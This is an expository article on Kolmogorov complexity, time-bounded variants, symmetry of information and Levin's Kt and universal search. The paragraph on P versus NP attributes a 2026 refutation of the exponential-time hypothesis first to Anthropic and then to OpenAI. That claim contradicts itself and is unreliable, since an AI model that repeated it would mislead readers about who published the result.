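# Resource-bounded complexity, speed priors and logical depth

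## Description length before time was counted, 1960–1973

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in a single object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s, beginning with Solomonoff in a 1960 report. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025), Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Kolmogorov a definition of information, and Chaitin a definition of randomness.

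Description length puts no limit on how long a program may run, so a program that finishes in a second counts the same as one of equal length that runs for billions of years. Since 1965 researchers have proposed several ways to account for running time. Resource-bounded complexity limits the time or adds a penalty for it. A speed prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses that favours fast programs. Logical depth is roughly the time that the shortest program for an object takes to run. These proposals all raise the question of whether counting time gives a better account of inference, and of the hypotheses that learners actually find, than length alone. They build on the older theory, which ignores time and needs only a few definitions.

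### Programs, the universal machine and K

The theory is about strings of bits, which can encode a text, a picture, a genome or a program. The usual model of a computer, which Alan Turing described in 1936, has a tape of cells, a head that reads or changes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules for what to do next. The machine performs one operation per step, and its "running time" is the number of steps. Since the list of rules is finite, a bit string can encode it too, so one can number all possible machines $T_1, T_2, T_3$ and so on. A *universal machine* $U$ is a fixed machine that takes a number $i$ and an input $q$ and does whatever $T_i$ would do with $q$. A laptop is roughly like this, since it runs whatever software its owner installs.

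One technical condition matters a good deal. The universal machine reads its program bit by bit and must know from those bits alone where the program ends. It follows that no valid program is the beginning of another; programs with this property are *prefix-free*. With the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, for instance, the stream 0111010110 splits in only one way, into 0, 111, 0, 10, 110. Prefix-free programs also obey Kraft's inequality:

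$$\sum_p 2^{-|p|} \le 1,$$

where $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits. The reason is simple. A program of length 3 lays claim to one eighth of all infinite bit sequences, namely those that start with it, and since no program begins another, the claims never overlap. Levin and Chaitin introduced this condition only in the mid-1970s. The original "plain" complexity of the 1960s let the machine notice the blank after the last bit, which amounts to a third symbol. For a string of $n$ bits the two versions differ by at most the order of $\log n$.

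The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$ is then

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\},$$

the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$ and halt. It can never be much larger than the string, because a program can always contain $x$ verbatim, together with its length and an instruction to print it.

The definition mentions a particular machine $U$, and it would be of little use if another machine gave wildly different numbers. The *invariance theorem* limits the damage. Let $V$ be another universal machine, and let $q$ be the shortest program that makes $V$ print $x$. Somewhere in the numbered list of machines stands $V$ itself, so there is a string of bits, a translator, that makes $U$ imitate $V$. Put the translator in front of $q$ and $U$ prints $x$. Hence

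$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + b,$$

where $b$ is the length of the translator. The same argument works with the machines swapped, so the two measures differ by at most a constant, and the constant does not depend on $x$. Python and Lisp may disagree about a string by the size of an interpreter and no more.

Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that how reassuring this is depends on whether the machines or the string are chosen first. If two machines are fixed first, the difference between their complexities per bit shrinks to zero as the strings get longer. But if the string is fixed first, anyone can design a machine on which a one-bit program prints it, so the gap between two machines chosen afterwards can be any size. A statement such as "$K(x)$ is about 100 bits" therefore presupposes a reasonable machine, chosen before anyone looked at $x$.

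### The universal prior and the coding theorem

Solomonoff wanted to know what probability to give a string before seeing any evidence. The proposal was to imagine a monkey at the computer instead of at the typewriter. If the monkey types random bits into $U$, a given program $p$ turns up with probability $2^{-|p|}$, and the chance that the machine prints $x$ is

$$P(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

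This is the *universal prior*. Each program has weight $2^{-|p|}$, and each string has the total weight of the programs that print it.

The sum was infinite in its original form. Bédard shows that this is because some machine ignores its input and always prints $x$, so every string, fed to that machine through $U$, is a program for $x$. There are $2^n$ inputs of length $n$, each with a weight proportional to $2^{-n}$, so every length contributes the same amount and the total diverges. Requiring programs to be prefix-free fixes this, since Kraft's inequality then keeps their total weight at most 1. The total is strictly below 1 because some randomly typed programs never halt. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made Solomonoff's approach rigorous in 1970–71. The variant for prediction adds up the weights of programs whose output *begins* with the data so far, then compares the weight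 of those that continue with a 0 with the weight of those that continue with a 1.

$P$ is universal in the sense that for every computable probability distribution $\mu$ there is a constant $c > 0$ such that $P(x) \ge c\,\mu(x)$ for all $x$. The prediction variant has the same property, and Sterkenburg derives from it a bound on error. If a predictor's loss on each bit is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, then on any sequence, however long, the universal predictor's total loss exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a fixed number of bits. The universal predictor is itself uncomputable, so one can only approximate it.

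The *coding theorem* ties the prior to the shortest program:

$$K(x) = -\log_2 P(x) + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for an error that stays below some constant for every $x$. One direction is immediate, since the shortest program alone contributes $2^{-K(x)}$ to the sum. The surprising half is that all the other programs for $x$, however many there are, never raise the total by more than a constant factor.

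The proof builds a machine that runs all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, so that one endless loop cannot block the rest. For every string, it keeps a running total of the weight of the programs that have printed it. Whenever the total for $x$ passes another power of two, the machine reserves a new codeword for $x$, whose length is about $-\log_2$ of the current total, plus one. Each new codeword for $x$ is shorter than the one before, so the shares they take up form a geometric series that sums to no more than $P(x)$, and by Kraft's inequality the codewords never run out. The last codeword reserved for $x$ has length about $-\log_2 P(x) + 1$. Given this codeword as input, the machine repeats the procedure until it reaches that codeword, then prints $x$, so the codeword is a program for $x$ of the required length.

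It is also extremely slow. To print a single string, it reruns every program until it reaches the right moment. The theorem is correct about lengths, but its proof ignores the time needed to achieve them.

### Why no program computes K

No general method can compute $K(x)$. Trying all programs in order of length until one prints $x$ fails because some programs run forever, and Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them in advance. A proof adapted from an old paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described in twenty syllables or less" rules out every other method too.

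Suppose some program computed $K$. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a bound $B$. If the code for computing $K$ and running the search takes 10,000 bits, and $B$ is one million, which takes about 40 bits to write in self-delimiting form, then the second program is about 10,040 bits long. But it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so no program computes $K$.

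One can approximate $K(x)$ from above by running all programs interleaved and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far. This length eventually reaches $K(x)$, but there is no general way to tell when it has, since a shorter program may still be running. No computable waiting time is always long enough, because the longest running time $B(n)$ of any halting program of at most $n$ bits grows faster than every computable function. Bédard sets this property of $B(n)$, the "busy beaver" function, as an exercise. $K$ is uncomputable because its definition puts no limit on how long a program may run.

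### Four strings and a slow one

Four strings, each a million bits long, give a feel for the measure. The sizes assume a compact programming language.

| String | Rough value of K | A program that comes close |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | tens of bits | a loop that prints 0 a million times |
| The first million bits of pi | a few hundred bits | a formula for pi and a place to stop |
| A million coin flips | about a million bits | the string itself, verbatim |
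| Pseudorandom bits from a 128-bit seed | at most a few thousand bits | the seed and the rule that stretches it |

The case of pi shows what description by program adds to ordinary statistics. In Bédard's version Alice wants to send Bob the first $10^{10}$ decimal digits. The frequencies of the digits look uniform, so a code based on them spends 4 bits on each, $4 \cdot 10^{10}$ in all, and grouping the digits in threes saves only about a sixth. Or Alice can send a one-line instruction to work out the sum

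$$4 - \frac{4}{3} + \frac{4}{5} - \frac{4}{7} + \cdots,$$

which equals pi, and to stop after ten billion digits.

After $N$ terms this series is still off by about $1/N$, so Bob would need something like $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ terms to get the first million bits of $\pi$. A formula that John Machin found in 1706 needs only a few hundred thousand terms, but its program is slightly longer. $K$ depends only on program length, so if the program for the slow series is shorter by even a single bit, it counts towards $K$ instead of Machin's.

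The figure for the coin flips comes from a counting argument. There are fewer than $2^{n-c}$ programs shorter than $n-c$ bits, so fewer than one in $2^c$ of the strings of length $n$ can have such a program. The chance that a million flips can be compressed by more than 20 bits is therefore below one in a million. But nobody can prove that a particular string of a million flips is one of the incompressible ones. Chaitin showed that a formal system of axioms can prove "$K(x) > k$" only for $k$ up to roughly the complexity of the axioms. For example, almost all strings of 6,000 bits have a complexity above 5,000. If the usual axioms of set theory came to 5,000 bits, a figure Bédard picks for illustration, they could not prove this for any of those strings.

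The pseudorandom string comes from a quick rule that stretches the seed, designed so that no fast test can distinguish the output from coin flips. Cryptographers later built a theory on this idea. The string has low $K$, like pi, but an observer without the seed could not tell it from coin flips in reasonable time.

Slowness is avoidable for all four strings, since zeros, pi and the pseudorandom bits all have programs that are both short and fast. Now consider a fifth string $s$, which is a million bits long. A 100-bit program prints it after $2^{40}$ steps, about 1.1 trillion, and no program of comparable length prints it sooner. For example, $s$ could be the final state of a simulated process that has to run for a trillion steps. Printing $s$ verbatim takes a million-bit program and about $2^{20}$ steps. On a machine that does a billion steps a second, the short program takes eighteen minutes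 and the long one a millisecond.

If a 100-bit program prints a string $s$, then $K(s)$ is at most 100, and the universal prior gives $s$ a weight of at least $2^{-100}$. The same bounds hold for a string that another 100-bit program prints in $2^{20}$ steps, even if the program for $s$ runs a million times as long. Neither $K$ nor the prior reflects this difference in running time, an omission that Kolmogorov himself pointed out.

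### Polynomial time, P and NP

Computer scientists call a method fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that on an input of $n$ bits it takes at most about $n^k$ steps, for some fixed $k$. A method that runs in *exponential time* takes something like $2^n$ steps. For $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million and $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, where one is given a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three true-or-false variables to take a stated value, and must decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. A proposed assignment of values is quick to check, but finding one that meets every condition may take a long search.

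Whether P equals NP remains open. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the chance that they differ at 96%. Many researchers also held the stronger belief that 3-SAT on $n$ variables needs fully exponential time, but in October 2026 Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. This has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm for the same task is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

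With a time limit, a proposed short program is also quick to check, though finding one may take a long search. For a string $s$ of $n$ = one million bits, a limit of $2^{40}$ steps is roughly $n^2$, which is polynomial in the string's length. If someone claims that a program of at most 100 bits prints $s$ within that limit, running the program checks the claim in at most eighteen minutes. Someone without the program has about $2^{100}$ candidates to search.

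## Fixed time limits and dependence on the machine, from 1965

Kolmogorov raised the problem of running time himself, in the closing remarks of the 1965 paper that introduced his measure. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, translate the passage. Some objects, Kolmogorov suspected, have a very short program from which one can recover them "only by unrealistically long computations". He planned to study elsewhere how the length of the shortest program depends on the effort allowed. If effort means steps, the quantity he had in mind is

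$$K^t(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\,\}.$$

That study never appeared. Semenov and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The first is that running time depends on the choice of computer, and there is no right choice. The second is that almost anything one tries to prove about $K^t$ soon depends on whether P equals NP.

Others took up the idea in the 1980s. Juris Hartmanis classified strings by limits on both the length and the running time of the programs that produce them. Michael Sipser used time-bounded complexity to show that every problem with a fast randomised algorithm lies in the "polynomial hierarchy", a series of complexity classes that extends NP. Roughly, only a few sequences of coin flips make such an algorithm give a wrong answer, so each of them has a short description, and any sequence without a short description gives the right answer.

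For a fixed string $x$, $K^t(x)$ can only fall or stay level as $t$ grows, because more programs finish in time, and it eventually reaches $K(x)$. The slow string $s$ from before has a verbatim program that takes $2^{20}$ steps and a 100-bit program that takes $2^{40}$. Suppose that no program much shorter than $s$ is faster than the 100-bit one. No program prints $s$ in fewer than about $2^{20}$ steps. From that point on, $K^t(s)$ stays near a million bits until $t$ reaches $2^{40}$, where it drops to 100 or less.

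The drop in $K^t$ can come arbitrarily late. For any computable time limit $t(n)$, there is a string of $n$ bits that no program shorter than $n$ bits prints within $t(n)$ steps, because there are fewer such programs than strings. The first such string has $K^t$ of at least $n$. But a program can find it by running every program shorter than $n$ bits for $t(n)$ steps and printing the first $n$-bit string that none of them prints. This program only has to contain $n$ and the rule for $t$, so the string's $K$ is of order $\log n$. The search takes roughly $2^n \cdot t(n)$ steps.

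Leonard Adleman gave a more concrete example in 1979. The number $2^{136}+1$ has a short description and is easy to compute from it, while a random number of that size has no short description. "The largest prime factor of $2^{136}+1$" is also a short description, but computing the digits from it requires factoring a 41-digit number. That took serious work in 1979, but a laptop can now do it almost instantly, so the example needs a larger exponent. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard at any size.

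Cryptographers can use such a drop to build a "proof of space", in which one computer convinces another that it is setting aside storage. Ball and Guan (2026), in *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space*, build one from strings that expand from a short seed in time $T$ but have no short description that expands in a smaller time $t$. The verifier sends the seed, the prover spends time $T$ computing the long string and stores it, and later the verifier asks for randomly chosen bits with a deadline below $t$. A prover who kept only the seed cannot rebuild the string in time. The construction relies on unproved assumptions, including that some problems solvable in exponential time need exponentially large circuits even when the circuits are allowed to guess.

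### One time limit, two machines

The invariance theorem said that changing the universal machine changes $K$ by at most the length of a translator. With a clock running, the translator also takes time. A universal machine has a fixed number of tapes and must imitate machines that may have more. The plain way is to write out the imitated machine's whole memory and update it at every step. *Rationally presented metric spaces and complexity* (2025) puts the cost of this at the order of $T(S+p)$ steps, for a machine with a program of $p$ bits that takes $T$ steps and uses $S$ cells of memory. Better bookkeeping keeps the cells near the head within reach and moves the distant ones rarely, which brings the cost down to about $t \log t$. The resulting theorem, as Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, state it, is that for a well-chosen $U$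 and any other machine $V$ there is a constant $c$ with

$$K_U^{\,c\,t\log t}(x) \le K_V^{\,t}(x) + c.$$

The time limits on the two sides of the inequality differ. Suppose the 100-bit program for $s$ runs on $V$ in $t = 2^{40}$ steps, the translator is 1,000 bits long, and the slowdown constant is 10. The logarithm of $t$ is 40, so $U$ has a program of 1,100 bits that prints $s$ in $10 \cdot 40 \cdot 2^{40} = 400 \cdot 2^{40}$ steps. At a billion steps a second, the running time grows from about eighteen minutes to about five days. The inequality gives no information about $U$ at the original limit of $2^{40}$ steps.

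The two machines can differ there by almost the whole length of the string. Let $U$ be $V$ with 399 idle steps after every real one. Each program prints the same string on both machines, so $K$ is the same for both.

| Time limit | $K^t(s)$ on $V$ | $K^t(s)$ on $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{20}$ steps | about a million | no program finishes |
| $2^{30}$ steps | about a million | about a million |
| $2^{40}$ steps | at most 100 | about a million |
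| $2^{49}$ steps | at most 100 | at most 100 |

Ball and Guan remark in a footnote that the choice of machine matters only up to an additive constant. For $K^t$ this is true only if the time limit is also allowed to increase.

A fixed time limit makes dependence on the machine a worse problem for anyone who wants an objective prior. Suppose each string's weight is the sum of $2^{-|p|}$ over the programs $p$ that print it within $t$ steps. With a limit of $2^{40}$ steps, the string $s$ gets at least $2^{-100}$ on $V$, but on $U$ its weight comes only from programs about as long as $s$ itself, and the one that contains $s$ verbatim contributes around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Without a time limit, the priors from two machines differ by at most a constant factor, which enough data makes irrelevant. No such constant covers all strings once there is a limit, and two reasoners who use different machines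 may never come to agree, even with the same limit and the same data.

Complexity theorists usually respond by ignoring polynomial factors. They accept a result if it holds for some limit $t$ and still holds when $t$ becomes $t^2$ or $t^3$. Ordinary computer models can simulate one another with at most polynomial slowdown, so such results do not depend on the model. But these results concern families of ever longer strings. For the single string $s$, squaring the limit turns eighteen minutes into about 38 million years. Semenov and colleagues describe a still coarser scale, whose limits are the busy beaver times $B(1), B(2), B(3)$ and so on. Changing the machine shifts the position on this scale only by a constant. But $B$ outgrows every computable function, so this scale restores invariance only at limits that no physical computer could reach.

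A time limit clearly helps inference in one way, by allowing a universal predictor that, unlike Solomonoff's, can be run. A predictor can be treated as a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each next bit at even odds. After $n$ bits, the gambler's capital is $2^n$ times the probability that the predictor gave to those bits. *Resource bounded Kučera–Gács Theorems* (Nandakumar, Akhil S and Tiwari, 2026) describes a method, due to Ambos-Spies, Neis and Terwijn, for pooling all gamblers that work within time $t(n)$. Machine $i$ in a numbered list of machines gets a share $2^{-i}$ of the money. Only the first few machines bet on the first few bits, and one more joins each time the data doubles in length. The pool freezes the stake of any machine that overruns its time or breaks the betting rules. The pool's capital then grows without bound on every sequence on which some $t$-time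 gambler's capital does, and the pool runs in time of order $t(n) \cdot n \log n$.

On a million bits, the pool therefore takes about twenty million times as long as the gamblers it matches. No polynomial-time gambler matches all the others, just as no computable predictor matches all computable ones. Which gamblers count as $t$-time still depends on the machine.

A string with a short, fast description can still be infeasible to predict. The pseudorandom string from a 128-bit seed has low $K^t$ even for modest $t$, but if the generator is secure, no feasible betting strategy makes money on it. Nandakumar and colleagues draw on a general version of this result. If one-way functions exist (functions that are quick to compute but infeasible to invert), then the compressibility of an infinite sequence measured by fast betting can differ from its compressibility measured by fast programs. $K^t$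 limits the time for *running* a program but not the time for finding it, so it overestimates what a learner could discover and is no better than $K$ in this respect.

### The coding theorem and the use of coins

The coding theorem relates a string's probability under the universal prior to the length of its shortest program. In a time-limited version, any string $x$ that a fast randomised process outputs with probability $\delta$ would have a fast program of about $\log(1/\delta)$ bits. The original proof relies on running every program, so it does not carry over. Luis Antunes and Lance Fortnow derived the time-limited result in 2009 from an assumption about circuits, but Lu and Oliveira consider that assumption far beyond what current techniques can prove and accept that assumptions this strong may be false.

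Without any assumption, one can prove versions of the theorem for measures that allow randomness. There are two main ways to let it in.

The measure $\mathrm{pK}^t$ is defined using a long random string that everyone can see. $\mathrm{pK}^t(x)$ is the smallest $k$ such that, for at least two thirds of the possible public strings, some $k$-bit program prints $x$ from the public string within $t$ steps. The coding theorem holds in full for this measure. If a process outputs $x$ with probability $\delta$, then $\mathrm{pK}^t(x)$ is at most $\log(1/\delta)$ plus a term logarithmic in the running time of the process.

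To see why, suppose a process flips coins and outputs $x$ with probability $2^{-100}$, so a fraction $2^{-100}$ of all coin sequences lead to $x$. The sender and receiver use the public string to choose a rule that assigns a random-looking coin sequence to each 103-bit label. There are $2^{103}$ labels, so on average eight of them get a sequence that leads to $x$. If the sequences assigned to any two labels are independent, the chance that no label leads to $x$ is at most one in eight. To send $x$, the sender transmits a label that leads to it. The receiver applies the rule to get the coin sequence, then runs the process on it to get $x$. This takes about as long as the process itself and doesn't require listing all the outputs. Finding a label that works may take very long, but the definition does not include that time.

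According to *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024), $\mathrm{pK}^t$ for polynomial $t$ is essentially $-\log_2$ of the time-bounded universal probability, which restores the link between priors and programs. However, the description can be decoded only with the public string.

The other measure, $\mathrm{rKt}$, needs no public string. The program flips its own coins and must print $x$ in at least two thirds of its runs. The measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, as Levin's $Kt$ does for programs without coins. The known coding theorem for $\mathrm{rKt}$ loses a factor of two, so it guarantees only that a string of probability $2^{-100}$ has a description of about 200 bits, plus smaller terms. Lu and Oliveira report that, under a cryptographic hypothesis, no compressor can do better if it must run in polynomial time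 even when the process that generated the string was slow.

For some primes, the best known bound on $\mathrm{rKt}$ is much lower than the one on $Kt$. People find large primes by testing random numbers, which is fast but gives a different prime each time. The hard part is making a program that uses randomness output the *same* prime in most runs. The fastest known method without randomness takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps to find a prime of $n$ bits, so the best general upper bound on the smallest $Kt$ of an $n$-bit prime is around $n/2$. Igor Oliveira and Rahul Santhanam showed that, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, infinitely many primes have $\mathrm{rKt}$ below $n^{\varepsilon}$.

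Coins probably do not make descriptions much shorter. If certain exponential-time problems need exponentially large circuits, as many researchers expect, then a pseudorandom generator can replace the coins, and the program only needs a suitable seed of $O(\log t)$ extra bits. $K^t$ with a polynomially larger time limit would then exceed $\mathrm{pK}^t$ by only a logarithmic term. The randomised measures would still be useful because they allow proofs that do not assume those circuit bounds.

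### Symmetry of information

Write $K(y \mid x)$ for the length of the shortest program that prints $y$ when given $x$. Kolmogorov and Levin proved that, for strings of $n$ bits,

$$K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y \mid x) \pm O(\log n).$$

The shortest way to describe a pair of strings, $x$ and $y$, is to describe either one and then describe the other given the first. It follows that $x$ contains as much information about $y$ as $y$ does about $x$. It also follows that $K(y \mid x) \approx K(y) + K(x \mid y) - K(x)$, which is Bayes' rule with description lengths in place of negative log probabilities. A measure of simplicity used as a prior should have this property.

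Symmetry of information probably fails under a time limit. Take two random 1,000-bit primes and their product $N$. About 2,000 bits describe all three numbers, since multiplication is fast. Describing $N$ first takes nearly as many, because different pairs of primes have different products. With unlimited time, the primes then need only the short instruction "factor $N$". With limited time, a hint may also be needed. If factoring is hard, the hint cannot be very short, because anyone could try all $2^k$ hints of $k$ bits and check each by multiplying. Describing $N$ first would then take more bits in total than describing the primes first. In Bayesian terms, the primes are a hypothesis that explains the datum $N$ perfectly, and Bayes' rule would put their description length given $N$ near zero.

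Luc Longpré and Sarah Mocas proved in 1993 that one-way functions rule out symmetry for $K^t$. According to Kabanets and Kolokolova (2025), in *Kolmogorov's Approach to P vs. NP*, Kolmogorov had already suggested in the late 1960s that refuting symmetry for $K^t$ might be a way to prove that P differs from NP. Longpré and Osamu Watanabe confirmed in 1995 that it would be, by showing that P = NP implies symmetry. For the public-coin measure, Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues (2023) showed that one-way functions exist if and only if symmetry fails on average for pairs that some fast process can generate.

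Kabanets and Kolokolova study the rule for many strings at once. This is stronger than the two-string rule, because each use of the two-string rule increases the time limit polynomially, and many uses in a row increase it beyond any polynomial. They show that the many-string rule, with a small error, holds if and only if some exponential-time problem needs exponentially large circuits and a fast algorithm can approximate $K^t(x \mid y)$. If that approximation problem is NP-hard, as evidence from cryptography suggests, then the many-string rule holds exactly when P = NP.

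As of October 2026, nobody had proved that symmetry of information fails for $K^t$ or $\mathrm{pK}^t$ with a polynomial time limit, though Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, describe the evidence for failure as strong. Detlef Ronneburger proved in 2004 that it fails for $Kt$, and Hu, Manor and Oliveira proved in February 2026 that it fails for $\mathrm{rKt}$, in *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations*. Their proof is by contradiction. If symmetry held for $\mathrm{rKt}$ with only a small error, a modest search could find, for every string, a near-optimal program that is also fairly fast. That would give an algorithm for estimating $\mathrm{rKt}$ in only slightly more than polynomial time, but Oliveira had proved in 2019 that no such algorithm exists.

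Symmetry of information still holds if the right-hand side gets much more time than the left. Moser and Stephan (2015), in *Depth, Highness and DNR degrees*, quote the theorem that for every computable time limit $t$ there is a larger one, $t'$, such that $K^t(x,y)$ is at least $K^{t'}(x) + K^{t'}(y \mid x)$ up to a logarithmic term. The original proof uses an exhaustive search, which needs the extra time.

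Memory limits are easier to work with than time limits, since an exhaustive search can reuse the same cells for each candidate. Longpré proved symmetry of information for space-bounded complexity in his doctoral thesis. The universal machine that rewrites its whole memory at every step is slow, but it needs only on the order of $S + p$ cells, so changing machines increases the space needed by only a constant factor. In one case, a space limit even gives a better result than no limit. Suppose one program produces the even-numbered bits of a string, each from the odd bits before it, and another produces the odd bits in the same way. Without limits, the two programs together can be longer than the shortest program for the whole string by about 0.4 bits for every bit of the string. Bauwens and Marchenko (2025), in *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive*, show that with a space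 limit the excess shrinks to a logarithmic term, provided the two programs get about $6n$ extra cells. But a space limit does little to exclude slow programs. A machine with a hundred spare cells can count to $2^{100}$, so a memory limit large enough to hold the million bits of $s$ would allow the trillion-step program, along with others that run far longer.

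## Levin adds the logarithm of running time, from 1973

With a fixed time limit, a program that finishes one step too late counts for nothing, and someone has to choose the limit. Leonid Levin's measure has no limit and adds a charge for time instead:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p\{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p) : U(p) = x\,\},$$

where $t(p)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes.

The logarithm comes from the number of steps needed to search for a program that prints $x$. Trying all $2^l$ bit strings of length $l$ for $t$ steps each takes $2^l \cdot t = 2^{\,l + \log_2 t}$ steps. Adding one bit to the length doubles this total, and so does doubling the time allowed for each string. $Kt$ therefore counts a doubling of running time the same as one more bit of program length.

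The slow string $s$ has a 100-bit program that takes $2^{40}$ steps, for a total of $100 + 40 = 140$. Printing $s$ verbatim takes a million bits and $2^{20}$ steps, for a total of 1,000,020. So $Kt(s)$ is 140, assuming no other program has a lower total. A string that another 100-bit program prints in $2^{20}$ steps has a $Kt$ of at most 120, whereas the bound on $K$ is 100 for both strings.

$Kt$ also ranks programs for pi more sensibly. The logarithm of running time adds about a million to the score of the program for the slow series. Machin's formula needs perhaps $2^{40}$ steps, which adds 40, so its score is lower even if its program is hundreds of bits longer.

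For programs that anyone could run, though, the logarithm of running time adds little. A computer doing a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have done fewer than $2^{89}$ by now, so the time term adds less than 89 bits for any program that could have finished on it. That is small next to the length of most useful programs. $Kt$ therefore ranks feasible hypotheses by simplicity much as $K$ does, and mainly gives a lower rank to the absurdly slow ones.

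Levin devised the measure as a tool for proving a theorem about search, which he published in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), a two-page paper without proofs. The paper also contains his independent discovery of NP-completeness, the fact that certain NP problems are as hard as any in the class, according to Computational Complexity's *The Levin Translation* (2024). The definition of $Kt$ is not in the 1973 paper. Allender, Koucký and colleagues, in *The Pervasive Reach of Resource-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity in Computational Complexity Theory*, trace its first publication to Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984), where it is written with natural logarithms.

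### Universal search

The procedure behind the theorem, now known as Levin search, works in phases. In phase $i$, it runs every program $p$ of length at most $i$ from the beginning for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, and it stops once a program has printed $x$. The table shows how many steps each program may use on a toy machine whose only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111.

| Phase | 0 | 10 | 110 | 111 | Total |
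|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 32 |

Suppose the program 110 prints $x$ after 3 steps and the program 0 prints it after 20. Phase 5 is the first to give 110 enough time to finish, while 0 would not finish until phase 6. The measure puts them in the same order, since $3 + \log_2 3$ is about 4.6 for 110 and $1 + \log_2 20$ is about 5.3 for 0.

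The total time is easy to bound. Phase $i$ takes at most

$$\sum_p 2^{\,i-|p|} = 2^i \sum_p 2^{-|p|} \le 2^i$$

steps, by Kraft's inequality. A program $p$ finishes in the first phase with $2^{i-|p|} \ge t(p)$, which means $i \ge |p| + \log_2 t(p)$. The first success therefore comes in phase $m$, where $m$ is $Kt(x)$ rounded up. All the phases together take at most

$$2 + 4 + \dots + 2^m < 2^{m+1} < 4 \cdot 2^{Kt(x)}$$

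steps, leaving aside the cost of switching between programs. The search cannot take much less than $2^{Kt(x)}$ either, because on a universal machine some short program loops forever and uses up its whole allowance in every phase. Without the prefix-free condition, phase $i$ could take $i \cdot 2^i$ steps.

The same search computes $Kt$. Every string of $n$ bits has a program that prints it verbatim, so $Kt(x)$ is at most $n$ plus a logarithmic term, which limits in advance how many phases the search needs. By the end of the first phase in which some program prints $x$, every program that could achieve the minimum has finished. $Kt(x)$ is then the smallest sum of length and log running time among the programs that printed $x$. For $K$, no computable time limit guarantees that the shortest program has finished. The search for $Kt$ takes exponential time, and cryptographers later studied whether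 a much faster method exists.

Levin also showed that $Kt$ is within about a factor of two of the smallest measure of its kind. The search lists all strings with $Kt$ up to $n$ in about $2^n$ steps. Suppose another measure $f$ also lets one list all strings of value up to $n$ in $2^n$ steps. Then a program can print any string $x$ with $f(x) = n$ by running that listing and stopping at $x$. The program needs a little over $n$ bits to store $n$ and the position of $x$ in the list, and it runs for about $2^n$ steps. So $Kt(x)$ is at most about $2n$, which is twice $f(x)$.

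### Changing the machine

Switching to the machine that idles for 399 steps after every real one made $K^t(s)$ jump at a limit of $2^{40}$ steps, but it raises $Kt(s)$ only from 140 to about 149. The 100-bit program now takes $400 \cdot 2^{40}$ steps, which adds $\log_2 400$, or about 8.6, to $Kt(s)$.

The translator between two machines adds its own length to $Kt(x)$, and a slowdown by a factor of $c \log t$ adds $\log c + \log\log t$. Since $Kt(x)$ is never much more than $n$, the $\log t$ of the best program isn't either, and $\log\log t$ is at most about $\log n$. Allender and colleagues therefore state that changing machines changes $Kt(x)$ by an additive term of order $\log n$. Levin had reduced this term to a constant by using a more flexible kind of machine, which can re-link its memory cells as it runs.

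If a prior gives each string $x$ a weight of $2^{-Kt(x)}$, the weights from two machines differ by at most a polynomial factor in $n$. Adding the logarithm of running time thus restores most of the invariance that the fixed limit destroyed. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, proposed in 2002, builds on Levin's schedule.

### Optimal up to a constant

Levin's theorem covers every problem whose answers are quick to check. Levin search gives each program the problem as input and checks whatever it prints. If some program $p$ solves instances $x$ in time $t(x)$, including checking, Levin search solves them in at most $4 \cdot 2^{|p|} \cdot t(x)$ steps, even if nobody knows $p$. Levin describes this running time as optimal up to a constant factor and an additive term. If P equals NP, some polynomial-time program finds solutions to all solvable instances of 3-SAT, so Levin search, which anyone can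 write down today, also finds them in polynomial time.

The drawback of Levin search is the factor $2^{|p|}$, which counts as a constant because it does not depend on $x$, but is about $10^{30}$ for a 100-bit program. At a billion steps a second, Levin search would take around $4 \cdot 10^{25}$ years to find the eighteen-minute program for $s$. For a one-kilobyte program, the factor is about $2^{8000}$.

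Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives an example of how weak a guarantee with such a constant can be. A cruder method runs the first program on a list at every second step, the next program at every second remaining step, and so on, which slows the $k$th program by a factor of $2^k$. This method is slower than Levin search by at most a constant factor, even though it looks far worse, because Levin search is itself on the list. If Levin search is the $k$th program, that factor is $2^k$.

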